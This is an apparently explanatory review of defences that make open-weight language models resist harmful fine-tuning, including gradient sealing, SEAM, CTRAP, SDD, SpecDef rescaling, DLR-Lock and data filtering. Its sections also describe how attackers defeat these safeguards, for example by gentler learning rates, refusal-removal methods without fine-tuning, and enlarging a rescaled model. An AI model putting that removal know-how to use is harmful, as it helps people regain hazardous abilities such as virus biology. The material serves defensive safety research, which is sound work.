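*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) starts from the observation that two models can behave identically and still learn at very different speeds. Its method simulates one attack, compared with hundreds in TAR, and uses it to find the parts of the network where the harmful learning happens.

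Their example is a tiny network whose output on a forbidden question is w × u, where u is the strength of an internal signal. Two models both have w = 0, so they output 0 and look equally safe, but u is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An attacker then trains the output towards 1 with a step size of 0.1. One step changes w to 0.1 × u, so the output becomes 0.1 × u², which is 0.1 in the first model and a hundred times smaller, 0.001, in the second. Unlearning methods that only suppress a model's answers leave u unchanged.

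In Llama and Qwen models, many such signals pass through gates. Each gate receives a number and applies a function called SiLU to it, and during training the learning signal gets multiplied by the slope of that function. The slope is 0.5 when the input is 0, about −0.05 at −4 and about −0.001 at −9. A gate with a very negative input therefore hardly learns. Gradient sealing makes use of this in three stages:

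1. Briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material.
2. Find the gates whose inputs rose most during that training.
3. Discard the copy, go back to the original weights, and train them to push the inputs of those gates below a negative threshold τ.

The training loss in the last stage is

L_sup + λ_s × L_seal + λ_r × L_ret.

L_sup suppresses forbidden answers and L_ret protects ordinary behaviour, as in other unlearning methods. L_seal is the average of max(0, u − τ)² over the selected gates, where u is now the gate's input and τ is the threshold. A gate adds nothing to L_seal when its input is below τ, and adds more the further its input is above τ.

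For the main comparisons, Li and colleagues adjusted every defended model to keep at least 95% of its original utility, which limits the alignment tax to 5%. In a separate experiment on a 2-billion-weight model, the sealing term alone lowered a combined utility score only from 0.706 to 0.702. Defended models also seem to remain trainable, since three small ones reached nearly the same loss as undefended models after harmless training on economics texts.

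The evidence for resistance is much weaker. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, an undefended model scored 65.4% on the hazardous biology questions and the sealed model scored 34.1%. But all nine defended models scored between 34% and 40%, including those with ordinary unlearning. The model treated with RMU scored 34.8%, yet when TAR's developers used their own attacks on a different model treated with RMU, its score climbed back to 64.9%. The 125-step attack was probably too mild to distinguish strong defences from weak ones.

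Li and colleagues also tested whether sealing stops a model from learning facts it never knew, using questions about invented authors. They scored the model on how much of each answer, counted back from the end, it predicted correctly. When the developer had rehearsed with the same questions that the attacker later used, sealing cut the score of the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 90.9% to 45.1% after five passes through the data. When the attacker used other questions about the same authors, the sealed model scored 92.9%, slightly more than the undefended one, though smaller models did show some benefit from sealing. This second case is the realistic one, since a developer cannot know which data an attacker will choose.

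The method also let most of the learning signal through on the 2-billion-weight model, where the average slope of the selected gates fell by about 24% on forbidden questions and by 11% on harmless ones. All these results come from single runs by the method's developers, who report no outside test. Given TAR's record, it seems wise to wait for one before relying on the results.

### Whether the lost ability is evidence of entanglement

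None of the defences that outside teams have tested combined full ability with lasting safety, as the argument about shared computation predicts. TAR's developers also found a trade-off within their method. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 made the model more resistant, lowering hazardous accuracy after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 62.5% to 54.7%.

But a trade-off within one method may not apply to another, and T-Vaccine and CTRL show that a defence can destroy a model's abilities while adding almost no resistance to later fine-tuning. A loss of ability alone is therefore no evidence that safety and ability share computation, since most ways of damaging a model do nothing to protect it.

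Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biology model with only TAR's initial safeguard, with only its rehearsals, and with both. Comparing the three shows where TAR's losses came from. The figures are again accuracy in percent.

| Version | Other subjects | Hazardous questions at release | Hazardous questions after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
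| Rehearsals only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The initial safeguard made the model safe at release but did little to resist the attacks, and it lowered accuracy on other subjects by 7.6 points. The rehearsals supplied nearly all of the resistance and lowered that accuracy by another 4.8 points. More than half of TAR's alignment tax therefore came from the initial safeguard, and a less damaging one might avoid much of that loss. RMU, for instance, lowered accuracy on hazardous subjects almost as far and lost only 1.5 points on other subjects, though nobody in these tests combined it with the rehearsals.

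Shared computation also seems unlikely to explain some of the losses. If hazardous biology shares computation with anything, it should be with ordinary biology, yet TAR's score on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. A likelier cause is that L_retain protects only the kinds of text in its harmless data, which were biology passages and general instructions. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of Booster and TAR, the capability loss shrank in five of six cases, even though they had selected only for low harmfulness. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.14 to 0.08. Losses that shrink this easily look more like the result of poor tuning than an unavoidable tradeoff.

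TAR's resistance doesn't seem to come from shared computation either. In the version with rehearsals only, the attacks lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 47.3% to 35.5%, even though most of them trained the model on hazardous text. The attacks probably broke the model, which fits the unstable first steps that Qi and colleagues observed. Shared computation would hinder an attacker under any training settings, but TAR's resistance largely disappeared when the testers changed their settings.

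## Making the model fail when its safety is removed

TAR probably resists removal partly because attacks broke the model, an effect its developers had not planned. Other researchers try to produce this effect deliberately, by training a model so that further training on harmful examples destroys its general abilities while everyone else can use and adapt it as before. If this worked, the model would have a large removal penalty without an alignment tax, a combination that is impossible according to the argument about shared computation.

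### An early version that blocked one task

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a released model to give an adversary no advantage on a harmful task over starting with the same network and random weights. They measured the advantage as the difference between the best scores the adversary could reach from each starting point by training on a fixed number of examples. If the released model reached 85% and the random network 70%, the advantage would be 15 points. The released model must also stay useful for the tasks its developer wants to support.

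"Self-Destructing Models" aimed to train BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to stay good at identifying a person's profession from a biography but become useless for identifying their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a network with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. During training, they simulated up to 16 steps of fine-tuning on gender and adjusted the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. An adversary then tried 50 combinations of settings and did no better starting from the trained model than from random weights, however many examples it had. Without the simulated fine-tuning, the training did not protect the model.

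The blocked model classified professions well, but Henderson and colleagues had trained it on professions throughout. They left to future work whether such a model can still learn other harmless tasks. They also did not test whether fine-tuning on gender damaged the profession classifier, so their experiment shows that a task was blocked, but it does not show the self-destruction that the name implies.

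### Setting harmful training against harmless ability

Later methods for chat models do aim for destruction. The method in Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), *Self-Destructive Language Models*, called SEAM, starts from two gradients. One, g_harmful, comes from the loss on harmful questions with harmful answers, and the other, g_harmless, from the loss on ordinary instructions. SEAM minimizes

L_ul + α × L_up + β × cos(g_harmful, g_harmless).

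Minimizing L_ul makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to teach them. L_up is the usual fine-tuning loss for refusing the same harmful questions. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

A small step of size η on harmful data changes the harmless loss by about

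−η × (g_harmless · g_harmful).

Suppose, for example, that both gradients have length 1 and point in opposite directions. Their dot product is −1, so a step of size 0.1 raises the harmless loss by 0.1. Learning to answer the question about the virus would then make the model worse at harmless tasks.

A well-trained model, however, is near a minimum of its harmless loss, where g_harmless is close to zero. If g_harmless has length 0.01, the same step raises the harmless loss by only 0.001. The cosine is still −1 because it ignores length, so SEAM's objective can look fully satisfied even though the first harmful step does almost no damage. Lasting collapse has to come from curvature, which determines how fast the harmless loss steepens as training continues.

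Suppose a model has a single weight x and a harmless loss of ½x², and harmful training starts at x = 0.01 and increases x by 0.1 per step. The harmless loss rises by about 0.006 after one step, 0.5 after ten and 50 after a hundred. If the curvature were 10,000 times smaller, a hundred steps would raise the loss by only about 0.005. Undefended models seem to be closer to this flat case, since harmful training usually leaves their abilities nearly intact.

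SEAM uses the curvature but does not set it directly. Making the gradients oppose each other requires calculating how each one changes as the weights move, and the exact calculation is too large for a model with billions of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate the change by shifting the weights very slightly, roughly along the other gradient, and computing the gradient again. The objective still applies only to the model's starting point, so it guarantees nothing about the hundredth step of an attack.

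Their measurements are consistent with damage that accumulates. When they attacked Llama 2 with very small training steps, its average score on four general tests was 45.5% after 2,500 steps, 39.2% after 12,500 and 25.7% after 50,000. When they removed the cosine term from the objective, harmful training left the model's abilities largely unaffected. When they removed L_ul instead, harmful training did less damage than with the full method.

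### What SEAM costs before and after an attack

The main experiments used the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. Capability in the table is the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA, a school science test and a test of choosing how a passage continues. Guessing would score roughly 25%. Harmfulness is an automated classifier's average score for the model's answers, out of 100. The attacks each used 1,000 harmful examples and differed only in the size of the training steps. Wang and colleagues repeated the attacks 20 times.

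| Harmful training | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Smallest steps | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Small | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Medium | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Large | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Largest steps | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The alignment tax is 0.8 points, and the removal penalty reaches 25 points. The SEAM model still refused harmful requests in fluent English after training with small steps, but it produced strings of unconnected short words after training with large steps.

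The model also remained trainable. After harmless fine-tuning, it scored 94.4% on classifying the sentiment of sentences, against 94.0% for the undefended model, and 89.7% against 90.0% on sorting news articles. It lost 1.5 points on school mathematics. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts, and its average capability rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%. This matters for users such as hospitals, which might worry that medical questions that merely sound dangerous would set off the collapse.

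Four other models give a less tidy picture of the tax.

| Model | Undefended | SEAM at release | Undefended after largest steps | SEAM after largest steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.1 | 59.3 | 53.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.9 | 63.3 | 56.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.8 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 55.2 | 57.0 | 26.0 |

SEAM lowers capability by 0.8 to 6.3 points, with the largest loss on the 8-billion-weight Llama. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 and capability exceeds 30%. None of the Llama 2 attacks described above succeeded, but the one with the smallest steps did when its harmful examples came from categories not used in SEAM's training. It left harmfulness at 11.7 and capability at 49.7%. Two attacks on the newer Llama models also succeeded. One left the 3-billion-weight model with a harmfulness of 17.5 and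 a capability of 40.4%, and the other left the 8-billion-weight model at 12.6 and 35.5%. Both models were still far less harmful than their undefended counterparts, whose harmfulness was about 78.

### Collapse towards a single word

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, chose a cruder form of failure, in which the model repeats one word whatever the user asks. Their objective is

L_align(θ) + λ × L_collapse(θ − α × g_harmful).

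L_align is the ordinary safety-training loss. The weights in the second term are those the model would have after one simulated step of harmful training. L_collapse is the average of −log p(e) over ordinary dialogue, where p(e) is the probability the model gives to one fixed token, such as "error". Minimizing the sum produces a model that behaves normally but moves towards repeating "error" if someone trains it on harmful data.

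This loss avoids the vanishing gradient. A good model is near a minimum of its harmless loss but far from a minimum of L_collapse, since it almost never outputs "error" mid-conversation. One harmful step can therefore change L_collapse a great deal. Suppose p(e) rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. L_collapse falls from 13.8 to 6.9, but the harmless loss rises by only about 0.001. If p(e) later reaches 0.9, the harmless loss has risen by about 2.3 and the model is useless. The early steps can thus move the model toward collapse while barely changing its answers.

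Yi and colleagues report that L_collapse rises during harmful fine-tuning, although by their formula it should fall as the model starts repeating the fixed word. Their sample answers are easier to interpret. After harmful fine-tuning, the model began one reply with three ordinary words and then repeated "error".

They measured the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful response after fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples.

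| Model | Ordinary safety training | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 36.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 30.7 |

On Llama 2, the protection weakened as the attacker's data grew. The figure rose from 2.7% with 300 harmful examples to 12.8% with 400, and the tests did not go beyond 500.

After harmless fine-tuning on each task, the three models' average scores were close to those with ordinary safety training: 93.7% against 93.0% on sentiment, 84.9% against 85.6% on news topics, and 40.7% for both on school mathematics. The main results include no general test such as MMLU, either at release or after an attack, so they establish neither the alignment tax nor the removal penalty. The developer also needs about 2.8 times as much training time, though only once.

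### Good answers to the wrong questions

In *SDD* (self-degraded defence), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) used ordinary fine-tuning on about 8,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a good answer to an unrelated question. For example, the model might learn to answer a question about how to kill someone with instructions for making coffee. The loss is the standard −log p(irrelevant answer | harmful prompt).

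Harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more probable and the model's original answers less so. Chen and colleagues reason that if the original answers are good, this must damage the model's ability to write good answers in general. But a model can stop answering questions about killing with descriptions of coffee and still describe coffee when asked about it. They prove that general ability falls for some settings of a simplified model, but they do not show that SDD produces those settings.

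They tested two versions of Llama 2 on MMLU and OpenBookQA, a four-choice science test. The scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Undefended | SDD at release | SDD after harmless fine-tuning | SDD after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, MMLU | 38.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 25.8 |
| Base model, OpenBookQA | 31.4 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 13.4 |
| Chat model, MMLU | 46.4 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 29.3 |
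| Chat model, OpenBookQA | 33.4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 13.8 |

There is no sign of an alignment tax. The base model gained 7 points on MMLU, probably because training on good answers taught it to follow instructions. Removing the chat model's safety lowered its MMLU score by about 18 points. After harmful fine-tuning, OpenBookQA scores were below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions.

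But Chen and colleagues give no capability scores for the undefended models after the same harmful fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the drop SDD caused. Undefended Llama 2 kept nearly all its ability in Wang and colleagues' attacks, which suggests that SDD caused much of the drop, though the two teams used different data and settings.

After both models were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, 80% of the undefended chat model's responses received the highest harmfulness rating, 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with none of the SDD model's. This measure excludes responses with any lower rating. Before any attack, the SDD model's average rating was 2.14 and the undefended model's was 1.06, perhaps because the judge rated the undefended model's plain refusals as safer than the SDD model's irrelevant answers.

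### The outside retest

Hossain and colleagues trained SDD and six other defences themselves. With SDD, the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level, which was 0.85 for the Llama model. TamperBench limits capability loss, so the search had found settings that stopped the refusals but left the models' abilities nearly intact, which SDD is supposed to prevent.

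The results may differ from the original ones partly because Chen and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2. The search over settings probably matters more, since a penalty that applies at one combination of settings may vanish at another. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM or CTRAP, so the figures above for those two methods come only from their developers.

### Whether a ruined model is a successful defence

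Under TamperBench's rules, a defence succeeds if every attack that stops the refusals also ruins the model. This is reasonable when someone is asking about a virus, because a model that repeats "error" doesn't help them.

The damage can be hard to repair. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed Llama 2 model on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, which raised its average capability from 24.5% to 25.8% at best. But someone removing the safety has no reason to repair a collapsed model, because they still have the released one. They lose one training run and can start again with gentler settings. The five step sizes tested on each model are only a few of the settings they might try, and two of SEAM's results on newer Llama models already fall between full protection and full collapse.

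In Wang and colleagues' own tests, people who tried to remove the model's safety while also training it on harmless data avoided some or all of the damage. But the model's harmfulness stayed below 10, so they did not get an unsafe model.

Wang and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they tried a known removal method that involves no fine-tuning. The method succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with the SEAM model and 99% with the undefended one. SEAM's trap depends on someone following the gradient of the harmful loss, which this method does not do. Adding 500 examples of more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%, by strengthening the refusals rather than the trap. Wang and colleagues gave no capability scores for these models after the removal.

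SEAM therefore links two kinds of training without making refusals and abilities depend on the same computation. If they did, refusals should have been hard to switch off in any way. Llama 2 could have a removal penalty of 25 points and an alignment tax of less than one because the penalty applies to only one way of making the model unsafe. So a removal penalty need not come with a matching tax. This result does not refute the argument about shared computation, which concerns safeguards that resist every way of removing them, because none of these three methods has produced such a safeguard.

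## Rescaling the weights to block further training

SEAM and CTRAP retrain a model so that harmful fine-tuning makes it collapse. Rescaling is a form of reparameterization that needs no retraining. It leaves the finished model's outputs the same, apart from rounding errors, but makes further training break down. It therefore has almost no alignment tax and shares no computation with refusals or any ability. If it works, it is a counterexample to step 3 of the argument about shared computation.

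### Why curvature limits the speed of training

At each training step, an algorithm moves every weight down the slope of the loss. The distance is the slope multiplied by a step size, which engineers call the learning rate. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as a weight moves, and it limits how large the step size can be. Take a single weight x with the loss ½Lx², which has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of L. The slope at x is Lx, so one step of size η moves the weight to

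(1 − ηL) × x.

If η is 1/L, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/L and 2/L it overshoots, but by less each time. Above 2/L every overshoot is larger than the last, and training diverges.

The steepest direction among a language model's billions of weights limits the step size for all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steepest curvature is 20,000 and the weight that training needs to change has a curvature of 2. At a step size of 1/20,000, each step covers one ten-thousandth of the remaining distance, so covering half of it takes about 6,900 steps. If the steepest curvature were also 2, the step size could be 1/2, and a single step would cover the whole distance.

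Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use this relationship to block training. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only slopes is sure to come within ε of the minimum after about

√(2LD² / ε)

steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. A developer could try to increase D, but a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the model in a bad minimum is not practical either, because such minima are rare and very hard to find. That leaves the curvature, L.

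### The same output with a higher curvature

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that a developer can rewrite a network's weights to give a minimum of the loss any curvature, from very flat to very sharp, without changing the function the network computes.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, illustrates how rescaling can hinder further training. Its output is a × b, and its loss is (ab − y)², where y is the target. If training changes only b, the curvature of the loss is 2a². When a is 1, the curvature is 2 and the best step size is 0.5. Raising a to 100 and dividing b by 100 leaves the output unchanged, but the curvature rises to 20,000 and the best step size falls to 0.00005.

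| a | b | Output | b after one step of size 0.5 | Output after that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 50.005 | 5,000.5 |

The two versions give the same outputs, but a training step that perfects one ruins the other. Rosati and colleagues' October paper on information content gives the general rule for plain gradient descent. If the developer multiplies one block of weights by α and divides its partner by α, training with step size η has the same effect as training the original model with step sizes of η/α² for the first block and ηα² for the second. In the example, b trains as if the step size were 5,000.

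In the example, however, the second version also reaches the target in one step if the step size is 0.00005, because its slope in b is 100 times as steep. High curvature slows training only when other weights also have to move, since they get the tiny step size without the steep slope. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues more generally that a large condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is necessary for slow training but not sufficient. The loss can still fall quickly if the slopes for harmful data stay large near the released weights. The formula with the square root has the same limitation, because it gives a number of steps that is sure to be enough, and training may finish sooner.

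### How SpecDef works

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, is Rosati and colleagues' method for applying this to a full-sized model. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least

σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂.

Here B is a weight matrix the developer chooses and σ₁(B) is its largest singular value. A and C stand for the data and the rest of the network, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of theirs. The cosines measure how well the directions that B stretches line up with A and C. Enlarging σ₁(B) therefore forces the curvature up unless the alignment is poor. SpecDef guards against poor alignment by changing several layers and many singular values at once:

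1. Select a few layers. The main experiments used five, chosen at random.
2. In each one, multiply the 25 largest singular values of a weight matrix by a number α.
3. Add an extra layer beside it that shrinks the same 25 directions by the same factor.

Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and α is 10,000. If the developer rescales only the first direction by α, the matrix stretches it by 30,000 and the extra layer shrinks it by 10,000, so together they still stretch the two directions by 3 and 1.

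To choose α, the developer finds the smallest step size at which the model still learns and takes its reciprocal. Many language models learn nothing below a step size of one millionth, which suggests an α of a million. After the rescaling, any step size is either too small to have an effect or large enough to make training diverge. The developer applies SpecDef once, before release. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-weight gpt-oss model took under 15 seconds. The extra layers make the model larger, and rescaling every layer of a model with 360 million weights increased it to 876 million.

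### What the tests found

With α set to 1,000, 100,000 or 1 billion, scores on MMLU and three other general tests changed by at most 1 point. Of the twelve scores, eight rose, three stayed the same and one fell. The alignment tax is therefore too small for these tests to detect.

To test resistance, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful questions and answers at five learning rates, three times each. They stopped a run when more than 60% of the model's answers were harmful or when the model diverged, meaning that its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) had doubled. The table gives averages for the lowest and highest learning rates.

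| α | Slowest learning rate | Fastest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rescaling) | 62% harmful after 293 steps | 75% harmful after 40 steps |
| 1,000 | 67% after 33 steps, at least one run diverged | 25% after 10 steps, at least one run diverged |
| 10,000 | 62% after 13 steps, at least one run diverged | 16% after 10 steps, all runs diverged |
| 1,000,000 | 4% after 10 steps, all runs diverged | 3% after 10 steps, all runs diverged |

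At an α of a million, every run diverged at all five learning rates by the first check. The middle rows are harder to interpret because the classifier that judged the answers also flags garbled text as harmful, so they may mix broken models with successful removals. On gpt-oss-20b, which Rosati and colleagues trained with LoRA, an α of 1,000 did not reliably prevent the model from learning, but 10,000 made every run diverge. In a separate test of whether a model could relearn hazardous biology, SpecDef also withstood every learning rate at a high enough α, while ten earlier defences, including unlearning, data filtering and TAR, each failed at one or more learning rates.

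Rosati and colleagues count divergence as a success for the defence, as the developers of self-destructing models do. An attacker might defeat SEAM by restarting training with gentler settings, but this doesn't help against SpecDef, because the slowest learning rate tested was already about the lowest at which an undefended model learned anything. Three training algorithms that account for curvature didn't get around the block either, though one of them, Muon, diverged in every run only once α reached 100,000.

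A weak rescaling can be worse than none, because algorithms that adapt their step sizes can benefit from steeper slopes. In tests on a model with representation noising, about 10% of answers were harmful after 2,597 steps at the slowest learning rate. With an α of 1,000 added, 71% were harmful after 40 steps, and none of the runs diverged. In the October paper, Rosati and colleagues likewise found that an output-preserving rescaling cut the time a small BERT model needed to recover a task from 280 steps to 25, and that a similar rescaling erased most of the advantage of a model trained on filtered data. A developer who rescales a model therefore has to check that α is high enough for every kind of training an ordinary user might try.

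### The loss of trainability

SpecDef blocks training on harmless data as well as harmful data, which Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation. A hospital that tried to adapt the model to its records would see training diverge, just as someone trying to remove the model's refusals would.

One possible remedy is to raise the curvature only for harmful tasks. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for linear models by adding terms to the pretraining objective that control the condition number, and also tries it on deep networks. This can work because the curvature depends on the training data as well as the weights. If a weight multiplies a feature z of the input, the curvature of a squared-error loss in that weight is 2z², so making the feature larger has no effect on tasks whose data never contain it. *Model Immunization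 Beyond Condition Numbers* adds a second goal, a plateau around the released weights where the slopes for harmful data are small, similar to the aim of gradient sealing. In July 2026, Rosati and several co-authors published work on controlling curvature for specific kinds of data.

This remedy works only to the extent that harmful and harmless tasks use different features. Questions about making a virus spread and about treating the infection probably share many features, so a developer who raises the curvature for one also raises it for the other. Entanglement would then still matter, but it would make the model harder to train on harmless tasks rather than less capable.

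### How far an informed attacker can undo the block

Rosati and colleagues also prove that their own approach has a limit. Their first theorem shows that changing the weight matrices is the only way a developer can make the curvature arbitrarily high while keeping the outputs the same. It assumes that the inputs are bounded in size and that the functions between the layers, along with their first two derivatives, do not amplify signals much. These assumptions are common, and under further technical conditions the result extends to transformers, the architecture of modern language models.

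The second theorem gives a cost at which an attacker can undo this. Let M be the largest singular value in the protected model. An attacker who understands the method can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times as large, again without changing its outputs. If M is a million, doubling the size brings it down to 1,000, and a model six times as large brings it down to 10. A developer who squares M, which takes no extra effort, forces the attacker only to double the size again. Rosati and colleagues conclude that their results rule out controlling the speed of training as a route to security.

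They measured the memory and time needed to restore normal training on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model whose safety training they could undo in 10 steps when it was not rescaled. With every layer rescaled, the model had to be made about 4 times as large for an α of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. At the largest α, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Many gaming graphics cards have that much memory, but the same multiple would be a serious expense for the largest open-weight models.

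The theorem gives an amount of effort that is sufficient for the attacker, but a method that takes less may exist. Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef as published is not secure against someone who recognises the extra layers. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) argue that the known ways of rescaling a network follow a few simple patterns, which an informed attacker can detect and reverse with negligible effort.

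A developer might hope to hide the block by training it into the weights. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained it to keep its outputs while becoming sharper or moving far from its original weights, using 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. Simple rescaling reaches such states easily, but none of the training runs did. They suggest the runs failed because the developer is using optimization to look for a model that resists optimization. A toy network is weak evidence about large models, but anyone who tried to disguise SpecDef this way would face the same difficulty.

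### Making each training step more expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues' alternative, DLR-Lock, increases the resources needed for each training step instead of the number of steps, so the limit theorems do not directly apply to it. Running a model requires only the current layer's results, but training requires storing every layer's results until the end of the step. DLR-Lock replaces part of each layer with a long chain of very narrow layers that has about the same number of weights and computes nearly the same function. For a model of width d and a chain of width r, the resources needed for ordinary fine-tuning grow at least in proportion to d/r, which is 64 for a model of width 4,096 and a chain of width 64.

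This estimate assumes that these stored results take up most of the memory and that the locked model learns from the same amount of data as the original. The chain only approximates the part it replaces, which causes a small alignment tax that shrinks as the developer spends more compute on the copying. The locked model also needs special software to run at close to the original speed. Sakamoto and colleagues tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked, and none of them regained efficient fine-tuning, but this is the developers' own test. As with SpecDef, harmless users need the same extra resources as attackers to fine-tune the model.

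### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, from security, where somebody is. An outside team, Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026), tested SpecDef in both situations in *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, using Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences. Developers often leave the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but anyone can add them back by fine-tuning on public data. After a strong rescaling, ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse than before at predicting how dangerous a virus is and which hosts it infects, and fine-tuning with LoRA did not improve it. An informed attacker recovered the ability to predict how dangerous a virus is, but needed more computation.

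Rescaling the weights is a counterexample to step 3 if "resists" means resisting accidents and unskilled users. The protection has nothing in common with the model's abilities, and it lowers benchmark scores by at most about a point. It gives no security against a skilled attacker, and Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can publish the unlocked model for everyone else.

SpecDef is also less useful against accidents than it looks, because it stops a hospital from damaging a model's refusals only by stopping the hospital from fine-tuning at all. That suits a model meant to be used as released, but an organisation that needs to adapt a model will probably choose another one. Rescaling does not block methods that don't train the released weights. The model computes the same outputs as before, so prompts that defeat its refusals should still work, and someone can still train a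 different model to imitate its answers.

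## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Most of the defences so far try to block the use of an ability that the released model still has. Unlearning and data filtering aim to release a model without that ability. If either worked completely, someone who removed the model's refusals would still get no help with the virus, and steps 2 and 3 of the argument about shared computation would not apply.

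### How fast unlearned knowledge returns

In the February 2026 paper that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues measured how fast models with ten earlier defences relearn hazardous biology. Nine of the defences modify a finished model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The tenth is a model trained from scratch on filtered data. They fine-tuned each model at up to five learning rates and counted the steps until accuracy on the WMDP biology questions passed 60%. The table gives averages over three runs, or the accuracy after 510 steps, when the runs ended, where a model never passed 60%.

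| Model | Accuracy at release | Slowest learning rate | Second-fastest | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no defence | 48.2% | 93 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 25.9% | not reached, 55.8% | 30 | 23 |
| Representation noising | 32.5% | not reached, 46.8% | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached, 30.7% | 66 | 66 |
| Data filtering | 40.8% | not run | not reached, 47.6% | 126 |

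At the three fastest learning rates, all nine modified models passed 60% within 90 steps on average. At the slowest rate, seven of the nine were still below 60% at the end, so a tester who tried only that rate would have judged those seven robust.

The undefended Llama also needed 10 to 93 steps to pass 60%, so the count includes some general practice at answering the questions. At the fastest rate, unlearning and related methods required 10 to 56 more steps than the undefended model.

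*Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. When the researchers fine-tuned the treated model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, its hazardous knowledge soon came back, so that knowledge was probably still in the model.

The filtered model held out longest, but the table does not give a fair comparison, because that model is weaker than Llama and the table leaves out its unfiltered version. The unfiltered version scored 52.8% on the full set of questions at release, below the filtered model's final 61.8%. Some of the filtered model's gain must therefore come from something other than restoring what the filter removed, perhaps from learning how such questions are usually answered.

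### The filter in Deep Ignorance

The filtered model comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a project by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each saw 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture with more scientific writing. The filter worked in three stages:

1. A language model read 15,231 papers on hazardous biology that experts had selected, and picked out technical terms unlikely to appear in general text. After some pruning, the list held 6,178 terms.
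2. A program searched every training document for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the 410 million web documents passed at this point.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining ones and removed those it scored above a threshold.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the keyword list flags, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the richer mixture. The weak filter uses the classifier on the richer mixture only, where it removed 5.0%. The researchers replaced the removed tokens with other text, so all the models trained on the same amount.

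Even the most demanding filter, which applied the classifier throughout, added only 0.83% to the training compute. That figure includes training the classifier and generating its examples.

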